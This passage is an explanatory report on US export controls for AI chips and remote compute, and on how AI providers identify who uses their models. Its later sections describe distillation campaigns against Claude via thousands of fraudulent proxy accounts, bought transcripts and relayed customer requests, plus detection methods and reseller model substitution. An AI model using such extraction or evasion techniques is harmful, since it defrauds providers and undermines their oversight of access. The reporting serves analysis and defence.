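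The rules themselves give the company a better defence. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, said "checking the box was sufficient" in the industry and that regulators need to say exactly what they want. Officials who thought Thailand and Malaysia were receiving too many chips could also have required licences for exports there before November 2026.

By December Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. Representative Brian Mast,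 who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Some of that criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the Justice Department is investigating.

The hearings also left it unclear who at Nvidia was accountable for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible, but Teter told them he was not in charge of compliance. On 30 November Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The company was still considering candidates.

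Nvidia will also require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its products. This should make it harder to pass off a replica as a working server. The software may be less useful in the first weeks after delivery, because it probably cannot report on a server until someone switches it on. Huang told the senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within about three weeks.

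## Establishing who uses rented compute: data centres in third countries

A physical inspection cannot show that a company in another country is renting a server, because the server is where the buyer promised to put it, has the right serial number and works. Smuggled servers, by contrast, are missing from their promised location, even if someone has put replicas in their place. Only contracts, payments and logins can show that a server's user is in another country, and until recently US law gave hardware sellers little reason to ask about these records.

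### Why renting was not an export

In a January 2009 opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS advised that renting out compute is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A foreigner's use of a program on a US server did not count as an export of that program, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

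This position suits AI training badly, though it was sensible for a company renting a few processors to run its payroll. A developer that rents several thousand chips for three months keeps the finished model, which is much of what it would have wanted the chips for.

BIS took some partial steps before it changed the rule. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement about supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for businesses headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS called such supply a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. But data centres did not have to stop using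 the chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

BIS had dealt with remote access directly in one rule, issued in January 2026, on selling chips such as the H200 to China. The recipient of a licensed shipment must screen its customers rigorously to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company that bought H200s with BIS's approval therefore had an explicit duty to check who logged in, while a Malaysian operator with more powerful Blackwell chips had no equivalent duty.

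### Three reported rentals

Details of the best-known rentals come from newspaper reports rather than court or agency records, so the names and chip counts are less certain than those in the smuggling cases.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training their employer's models. The employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to rent through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

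A compliance officer who checked only where the customer was registered would have recorded it as Malaysian. The customer's offshore parent was the reason to ask more questions, because the company register could not show who owned the parent. Network records would not have helped much, because the training data was flown in rather than sent over a network.

The newspaper reported a second case in November 2025. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for roughly $100 million. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was to use the chips. Nvidia's customer was Aivres, and only Indosat had a contract with INF Tech.

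The largest case was in Japan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company that had until recently sold marketing services, was running a site in Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell chips. Most of them reportedly served Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, under a contract made through another firm.

None of these rentals needed a US licence under the usual reading of the rules at the time. Other claims about Chinese use of restricted chips are harder to assess. In a social-media post mentioned by Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the developers could have either rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*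 (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for suspected diversion, also supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

### The basic requirement of the November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule. It therefore took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, and BIS is collecting comments now that it is in force.

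Its main provision is a new section of the EAR, §744.24. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it has knowledge that three things are true:

- The hardware is going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP.
- That access is to or for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5.

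Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company falls under the rule, but the Shanghai office of a French company normally does not.

As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular shipment, which lets the agency act on intelligence the company does not have.

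BIS will review applications case by case. By contrast, it applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Chinese developer might therefore have a better chance of permission to rent a Blackwell chip than to buy one. This has some logic, because BIS can require the operator to cut off a tenant but can't recall a chip from China. However, case-by-case review gives little indication of how many applications will succeed.

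### Counting the compute

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total across all the chips concerned. The National Law Review commentary on the rule calculated how much common hardware it takes to pass 12,000,000:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the line |
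|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold applies to the computing power available to the covered companies, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer stays below it.

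Sites can also count together. BIS defines *linked data centres* as separate facilities that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents a Chinese developer 800 H100s at three linked sites:

| Site | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 4,749,600 |
| B | 300 | 4,749,600 |
| C | 200 | 3,166,400 |
| Total | 800 | 12,665,600 |

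No single site comes close to 12,000,000, but the total exceeds it, so the operator's supplier needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. If the developer rented 43 fewer chips, the total would be 11,984,824 and this part of the rule would not apply.

Overseers used to looking for very large data centres will probably find the threshold surprisingly low. It is less than half the yearly allowance per customer in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and that allowance applied to purchases rather than access. BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new threshold draw only about one megawatt.

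All three reported rentals would exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. The Malaysian servers would come to about 38 million if each held eight H100s. Even half of the 15,000 chips in Osaka would come to 270 million if they were B200s.

It is not fully clear how to count chips rented to several customers. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator, the most natural reading is that the chips are added together, because the threshold refers to access for "companies". But the introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity", so an operator with many small Chinese customers would be wise to ask BIS.

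The calculation also seems to leave out rental time. TPP measures speed, so a customer who rents 758 H100s for a day crosses the threshold, while one who rents 757 for a year does not, despite getting about 365 times as much computing. BIS may have preferred TPP because a seller can work it out from a parts list, but chip-hours would be a better measure of how much training a customer could do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comments.

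### Access through another company

Access counts if it is "to or for" a covered company, so access through intermediaries is included. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a customer outside the listed countries if it trains AI models for a company inside them, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company.

Suppose a software firm in Singapore, with Singaporean owners, rents 800 H100s from a data centre operator and uses them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The firm passes every ownership check. The client has no account with the operator, but the 12,000,000 threshold applies because the computing was done for the client. The operator would need to see the firm's contracts with its clients to find this out.

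The scope of "providing models" is less clear. Read literally, the phrase could cover a European developer that trains a general-purpose model on rented chips and later sells access to it worldwide, including to a few Chinese businesses. BIS probably had contract training in mind, but an operator can't be sure.

Data centre operators have better information than anyone else in the chain. They know who signed the contract, who pays and which accounts log in, but they usually can't see what a tenant is computing, because large tenants run their own software on whole servers and may encrypt their data. An operator can therefore find out on its own that a tenant is Chinese-owned, but it needs the tenant's cooperation to find out that the tenant is working for someone else.

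### Changes after the hardware arrives

A tenant may arrive long after the seller has finished its checks. Under the new rule, a change from a permitted use to a restricted one counts as a transfer (in-country), even if the chip never moves. Whoever controls the hardware at that point needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. A company that buys a data centre with existing tenants would have to count their compute too. According to WilmerHale, the requirement has no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies.

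Suppliers have to tell foreign operators about the rule so that the operators can comply with it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships chips without a licence must notify the recipient that using them later for the restricted purpose will require one. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

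The duty also still applies when the chips are built into another product. Foreign-made goods containing only a small share of US content often fall outside the EAR, but a reexporter cannot rely on that exemption for these chips if it knows of the restricted use.

This part of the rule deals with conduct that the supplier can't observe. The notice prevents the operator from claiming ignorance of the law, but it doesn't reveal when the tenant has changed. A supplier that wants to know needs a right to continue receiving information after delivery, and it has the most leverage to secure that right before it ships.

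### Checking the customer's customers

Under a note to §744.24, BIS expects a seller that says it had no knowledge to obtain enough information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

The licence requirement depends on where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located, but an operator also has to identify who owns and controls the company. BIS says it wants to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Suppose a start-up has its legal headquarters in Singapore, but its founder and majority owner lives in Beijing. The operator has to identify that ownership, but it is less clear whether a licence is then needed. Holland & Knight thinks the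 note takes a broad view of what an ultimate parent is, while Jones Day describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people like this founder own or control. A seller should record the ownership and get advice, or ask BIS, before shipping.

If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS treats that as a red flag. The seller is then presumed to have knowledge and must resolve the red flag before going ahead. Distributors that used to avoid asking now have a strong incentive to ask, because missing information counts against them.

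However, the presumption applies only when an operator leaves questions unanswered. A customer list that is complete and plausible but false would not trigger it, and the operator has a motive to lie because it wants the chips and the tenant's rent. A seller could ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as bank confirmation of who pays the largest tenants, and an auditor could compare the list with login records.

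### Existing services, recommender systems and five countries

Operators that were providing significant computing power to covered companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to data centres, although CyberScoop reported that they were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. A separate 30-day period protects certain shipments already on their way.

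The deadline is tight because an operator must have a licence by then, not just have applied for one, and BIS's regulations allow it up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case. The provision doesn't define "significant", although A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume the same 12,000,000 threshold. WilmerHale also point out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would exempt an operator from. That matters if an operator has bought all the chips it needs, because the threat of restrictions on future exports mainly affects companies that want more.

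Computing power used only for *commercial recommender systems* is exempt if someone files a report with BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social networks do. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

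The system must be both designed and used exclusively for recommendations. A Chinese video company that ranked clips during the day and trained a chatbot on the same chips at night would not qualify. Both jobs can keep the chips equally busy, so the operator can't easily tell them apart by power use or running time. It would have to rely on the tenant's declaration unless it had a contractual right to more information.

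The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use. BIS says these countries pose an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. When it decides applications, BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates on enforcement.

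This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month on the parties and their parents, any further end users, the destination, and the model, quantity and TPP of the products. A US cloud company can ship chips to its own site in Johor without this licence, but it would still need a licence under §744.24 if it intended to rent enough of them to a Chinese developer.

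If the rule had been in force earlier and no exemption had applied, BIS would have reviewed the sales behind the Malaysian and Indonesian rentals before the hardware arrived. Japan is not on the list of five, so the seller makes the first check for a site like the one in Osaka. If the seller asks the wrong questions, BIS may never see the transaction.

Malaysia, one of the affected countries, is also planning to collect its own information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. If Malaysia does this, an investigator could compare an operator's imports with what its suppliers say they sent, but the disclosures would not identify the operator's tenants.

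### The control on model weights

The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on the unpublished weights of advanced AI models.

BIS now regulates the computing power used to train a model but no longer regulates the model's weights. If an operator discovers after months of training that it should have refused a customer, it can close the account and may have to answer to BIS for providing the access. By then the customer probably has a copy of the weights, and this rule gives BIS no separate power over them. Checks before and during a rental therefore matter more than they would if BIS also controlled the finished model.

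### Did the older rules already cover rentals?

BIS says some of these rentals were illegal before November 2026 because they broke its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country, §744.23(a)(3). In the introduction to the new rule, BIS writes that the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that such an entity receives or uses itself. In BIS's view, it also applied if such an entity was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, using more than 50% of its total compute. BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves.

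The 50% test and the new threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP cover different rentals, so a seller has to do both calculations. Suppose a small site has 500 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese developer. The developer has 60% of the compute, so the older control applies on BIS's reading, but the aggregate TPP is only about 4.7 million, which is below the new threshold. At a site with 20,000 H100s, a developer renting 800 has only 4% of the compute but exceeds the new threshold.

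Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) states that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. BIS's own statements give good reason to doubt its assertions. It had twice said that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. In May 2025 it warned about training models for Chinese companies only as a red flag for weapons or military intelligence, which would have been odd if it already prohibited the activity for any purpose. In the new rule, BIS describes the control both as new and as "a logical extension of existing controls".

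BIS can reconcile §744.23 with its 2009 opinion. The opinion was about whether a cloud company exports something when it rents out computing time, whereas §744.23 is about the earlier sale of the chips to the cloud company, which nobody doubts is an export. The chips could therefore be "for" the tenant when they were sold, even if the later rental was not an export. This is a reasonable reading of the words, and a fairly strong one where the seller knew at the time that one Chinese tenant would take the whole site.

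A supplier that checked the 2009 opinion and the text of the 2023 rule could argue that it had no fair warning of that reading. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that courts should not defer to an agency's new interpretation of its own rule if it would create unfair surprise. The argument would be much weaker for a supplier that had discussed the Chinese tenant in its emails and structured the sale to keep the tenant's name out of the documents.

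### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to go further by regulating a service that foreign companies provide abroad. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025 and the House passed it, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

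The doubts are stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has a strong legal basis for requiring a licence to ship a chip, since it has long set conditions on who may use exported goods and for what. Its basis is weaker when an operator outside the United States bought its chips lawfully years ago and now takes on a new tenant. BIS then has to argue that the new rental is a transfer (in-country). The EAR's definition of that term includes a change of end use, but the chip stays with the same owner in the same rack.

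Courts may not settle this until a company contests a penalty, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency. Most suppliers will probably comply in the meantime, since losing access to American chips would hurt their business more than losing a Chinese tenant.

The origin of the rule adds some uncertainty about enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to interpret the rule and grant the licences, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule at all.

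### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and its note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center". Chips that Nvidia delivers to Virginia have not left the United States, so the section doesn't cover computing power rented from a site there, as the National Law Review commentary points out. An operator in Malaysia needs a licence to start renting 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, but an operator in Virginia doesn't need one under this section. Other US restrictions might still apply to a particular customer.

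The gap is smaller in practice than on paper, because a US operator has staff and assets within reach of American courts, and investigators can demand its customer records without asking another government for help. But investigators first need a reason to look, and this rule does not require a US operator to check who owns its tenants or to report them. The Remote Access Security Act might have filled the gap, since it addressed access through cloud services rather than shipments. BIS could also act in response to public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, but it would face the same question about its authority.

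## Establishing who uses a model: resellers, proxy accounts and contractors

A company that rents thousands of chips has to negotiate with a data-centre operator, so the operator learns at least a name. But opening a model account can take minutes, and the holder can then let anyone send requests through it. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access controls chips and the compute they provide, so it does not cover these accounts. Most limits on who may use an American model come from the provider's terms of service.

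### What a provider can see

To enforce those terms, a provider needs to know what requests contain and who sends them. The route requests take often hides one or both.

| Route | Can the provider read the requests? | Who knows the end user? | Who can cut off that user alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Usually | The provider, if the customer was honest | The provider |
| Cloud marketplace | Often not | The cloud company | The cloud company |
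| Reseller or application | Usually, but under the reseller's name | The reseller | The reseller |
| Contractor's closed system | Usually not | The contractor and its client | The contractor or its client |
| Pool of proxy accounts | Yes, scattered over many accounts | The pool's operator, perhaps | The pool's operator |

Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its cloud marketplace for other developers' models, that those developers cannot see the prompts or the answers. This protects customers' secrets, but it makes Amazon the only company that can look for misuse. These terms vary between cloud companies and between models.

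Many people can use a model through one reseller's account. If the company selling a coding tool with 10,000 subscribers won't tell the model provider which of them sent a request, the provider can only let the use continue or cut off all 10,000.

Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company disabled both models for every customer instead of sorting users by nationality. The law firm notes that customers had built the models into internal tools and automated workflows, so checking logins would not have been enough. Anthropic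 later announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July.

Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers against a specific frontier model. The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice that a foreigner's use of hosted software is not an export of that software.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred use from China and other unsupported regions, but companies based there were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to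 the Financial Times, cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Suppose two Chinese companies each own 30% of a firm in Singapore. Together they own 60%, so the most natural reading of the rule is that the firm is barred. If one Chinese company owned 45% and could appoint most of the directors, its stake would be below the 50% threshold, but the firm might still be barred under the broader test of control. Anthropic has to know who the shareholders are to apply either test, and a customer that gives a false name is unlikely to be honest about its owners.

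### The February 2026 allegations

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from distilling Claude.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or under 1%, to DeepSeek.

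The developers allegedly reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The proxy service is the intermediary and the developer buying access is the principal, but neither appears in Anthropic's customer records, which list only thousands of apparently separate people.

The totals work out at about 690 exchanges per account. Over two months, that would be 11 or 12 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. Individual accounts will have varied a lot, but with an average this ordinary, reviewing them one at a time would achieve little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding huge numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities.

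Finding a campaign doesn't establish who is behind it. Anthropic says it attributed each one with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

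A match to named employees is fairly strong evidence if Anthropic has described it correctly. The timing evidence would be weak by itself, since many developers work on similar products at the same time. In both cases outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox that the company could not say precisely how much the three had improved their models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China's government has since rejected such claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them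 to hold back Chinese AI.

Tom's Hardware also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves be accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles. The complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it doesn't rebut the allegation of fraudulent accounts.

Other American developers have made similar claims. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI told a House committee in a February 2026 memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third parties. That same month, Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, so the practice is probably not confined to China.

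### Larger campaigns and relayed customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
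| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages are based on the assumption that "May to July" means three full months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high because its period was much shorter.

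Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking an account to one developer therefore doesn't show that every request sent through it came from that developer.

The remaining two cases involve a different kind of intermediary. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also alleges that MiniMax set up a front company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, without disclosing its parent, in order to collect customers' exchanges. As evidence of this motive, Anthropic points out that the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but a reseller might also specialise in American models because customers in China cannot buy them directly.

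Moonshot also allegedly deceived its own customers by forwarding almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. One of Moonshot's customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance records of one person in Chengdu. Anthropic could read that request, but most of the accounts in the network appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The customer presumably did not know that an American company was receiving his data.

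### What the US government has done

White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation in an April 2026 memo and promised to share information with American developers. The White House has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

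In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

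The advisory also has errors, or at least loose wording. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to use it.

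The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American developers improve detection, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Comparing activity is the most promising measure, because each company sees only its own part of a distillation campaign. Altering answers is riskier. If a suspected distiller is relaying its own customers' requests, as Moonshot allegedly did, a customer who knows nothing about distillation may receive the worse answer.

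### How well the new defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed in October, on early evidence, that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the amount of Claude's reasoning extracted. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Z.ai, which it named as an example, had not responded to a request for comment.

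These figures cover only extraction that Anthropic can detect on its own platform. They exclude transcripts that a developer buys from a third party. Tom's Hardware describes this practice as much harder to stop because the conversations may come from legitimate accounts. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic expects both sides to keep adapting to each other and has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the defences.

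Anthropic says the defences wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 in every ten million. CNN Chile reports that some developers had to update their software and that Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue from distillers. The lost revenue affects how far any provider's monitoring can be trusted, since providers have a financial reason to keep a proxy service that pays its bills.

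### What customers of unofficial resellers receive

Customers of an unofficial reseller can't be sure which model is answering them, either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited services that claim to sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the official provider doesn't offer it, but don't document where that access comes from. They excluded both marketplaces such as Microsoft's Azure and routing companies that disclose their suppliers.

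The search for these services started with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of 92 projects that had published code and used a commercial language model, 21 had gone through at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search for the same web addresses found 17 services, which had been used in 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time of writing.

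Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used a technique called fingerprinting, which involves sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, and in three more they were unusually far from those of the official version. Two services advertising GPT-5, for example, returned answers that most resembled those of a small, freely available Chinese model.

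Fingerprinting can't prove which model is running, but error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. When the researchers tested the method on systems they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so not every mismatch was a cheap substitute.

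Models accessed through resellers could perform badly even when their fingerprints were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions when used directly, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers suspect that the resellers limited how much the model could reason before answering to save money. Higher prices did not predict better results.

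The detailed findings cover only three services in late 2025, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14. An organisation that finds its staff or contractors using such a service should still assume it doesn't know which model produced the work or who kept a copy of the prompts.

### Claude in the US military

Even lawful access through a contractor can leave the provider unable to see how its model is used. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform. The Defense Department signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025.

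Fox News mentions reports that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used it through Palantir. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation, but said that every use had to comply with its policies. An administration official told Axios that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask an intermediary how its own model had been used.

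The department and Anthropic then disagreed over who could set limits on Claude's use. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do, and that commanders can't have a company's policy interrupting an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

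On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

In the litigation, Anthropic's executives stated that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude on classified systems, and could not alter or switch off the model there. The statement helps Anthropic answer the government's fear that it might sabotage an operation, but it also means that Anthropic could not check whether the military kept its promises on the two exceptions. Someone inside the government, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the classified records,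 would have to do that.

### Mythos and the vendor's environment

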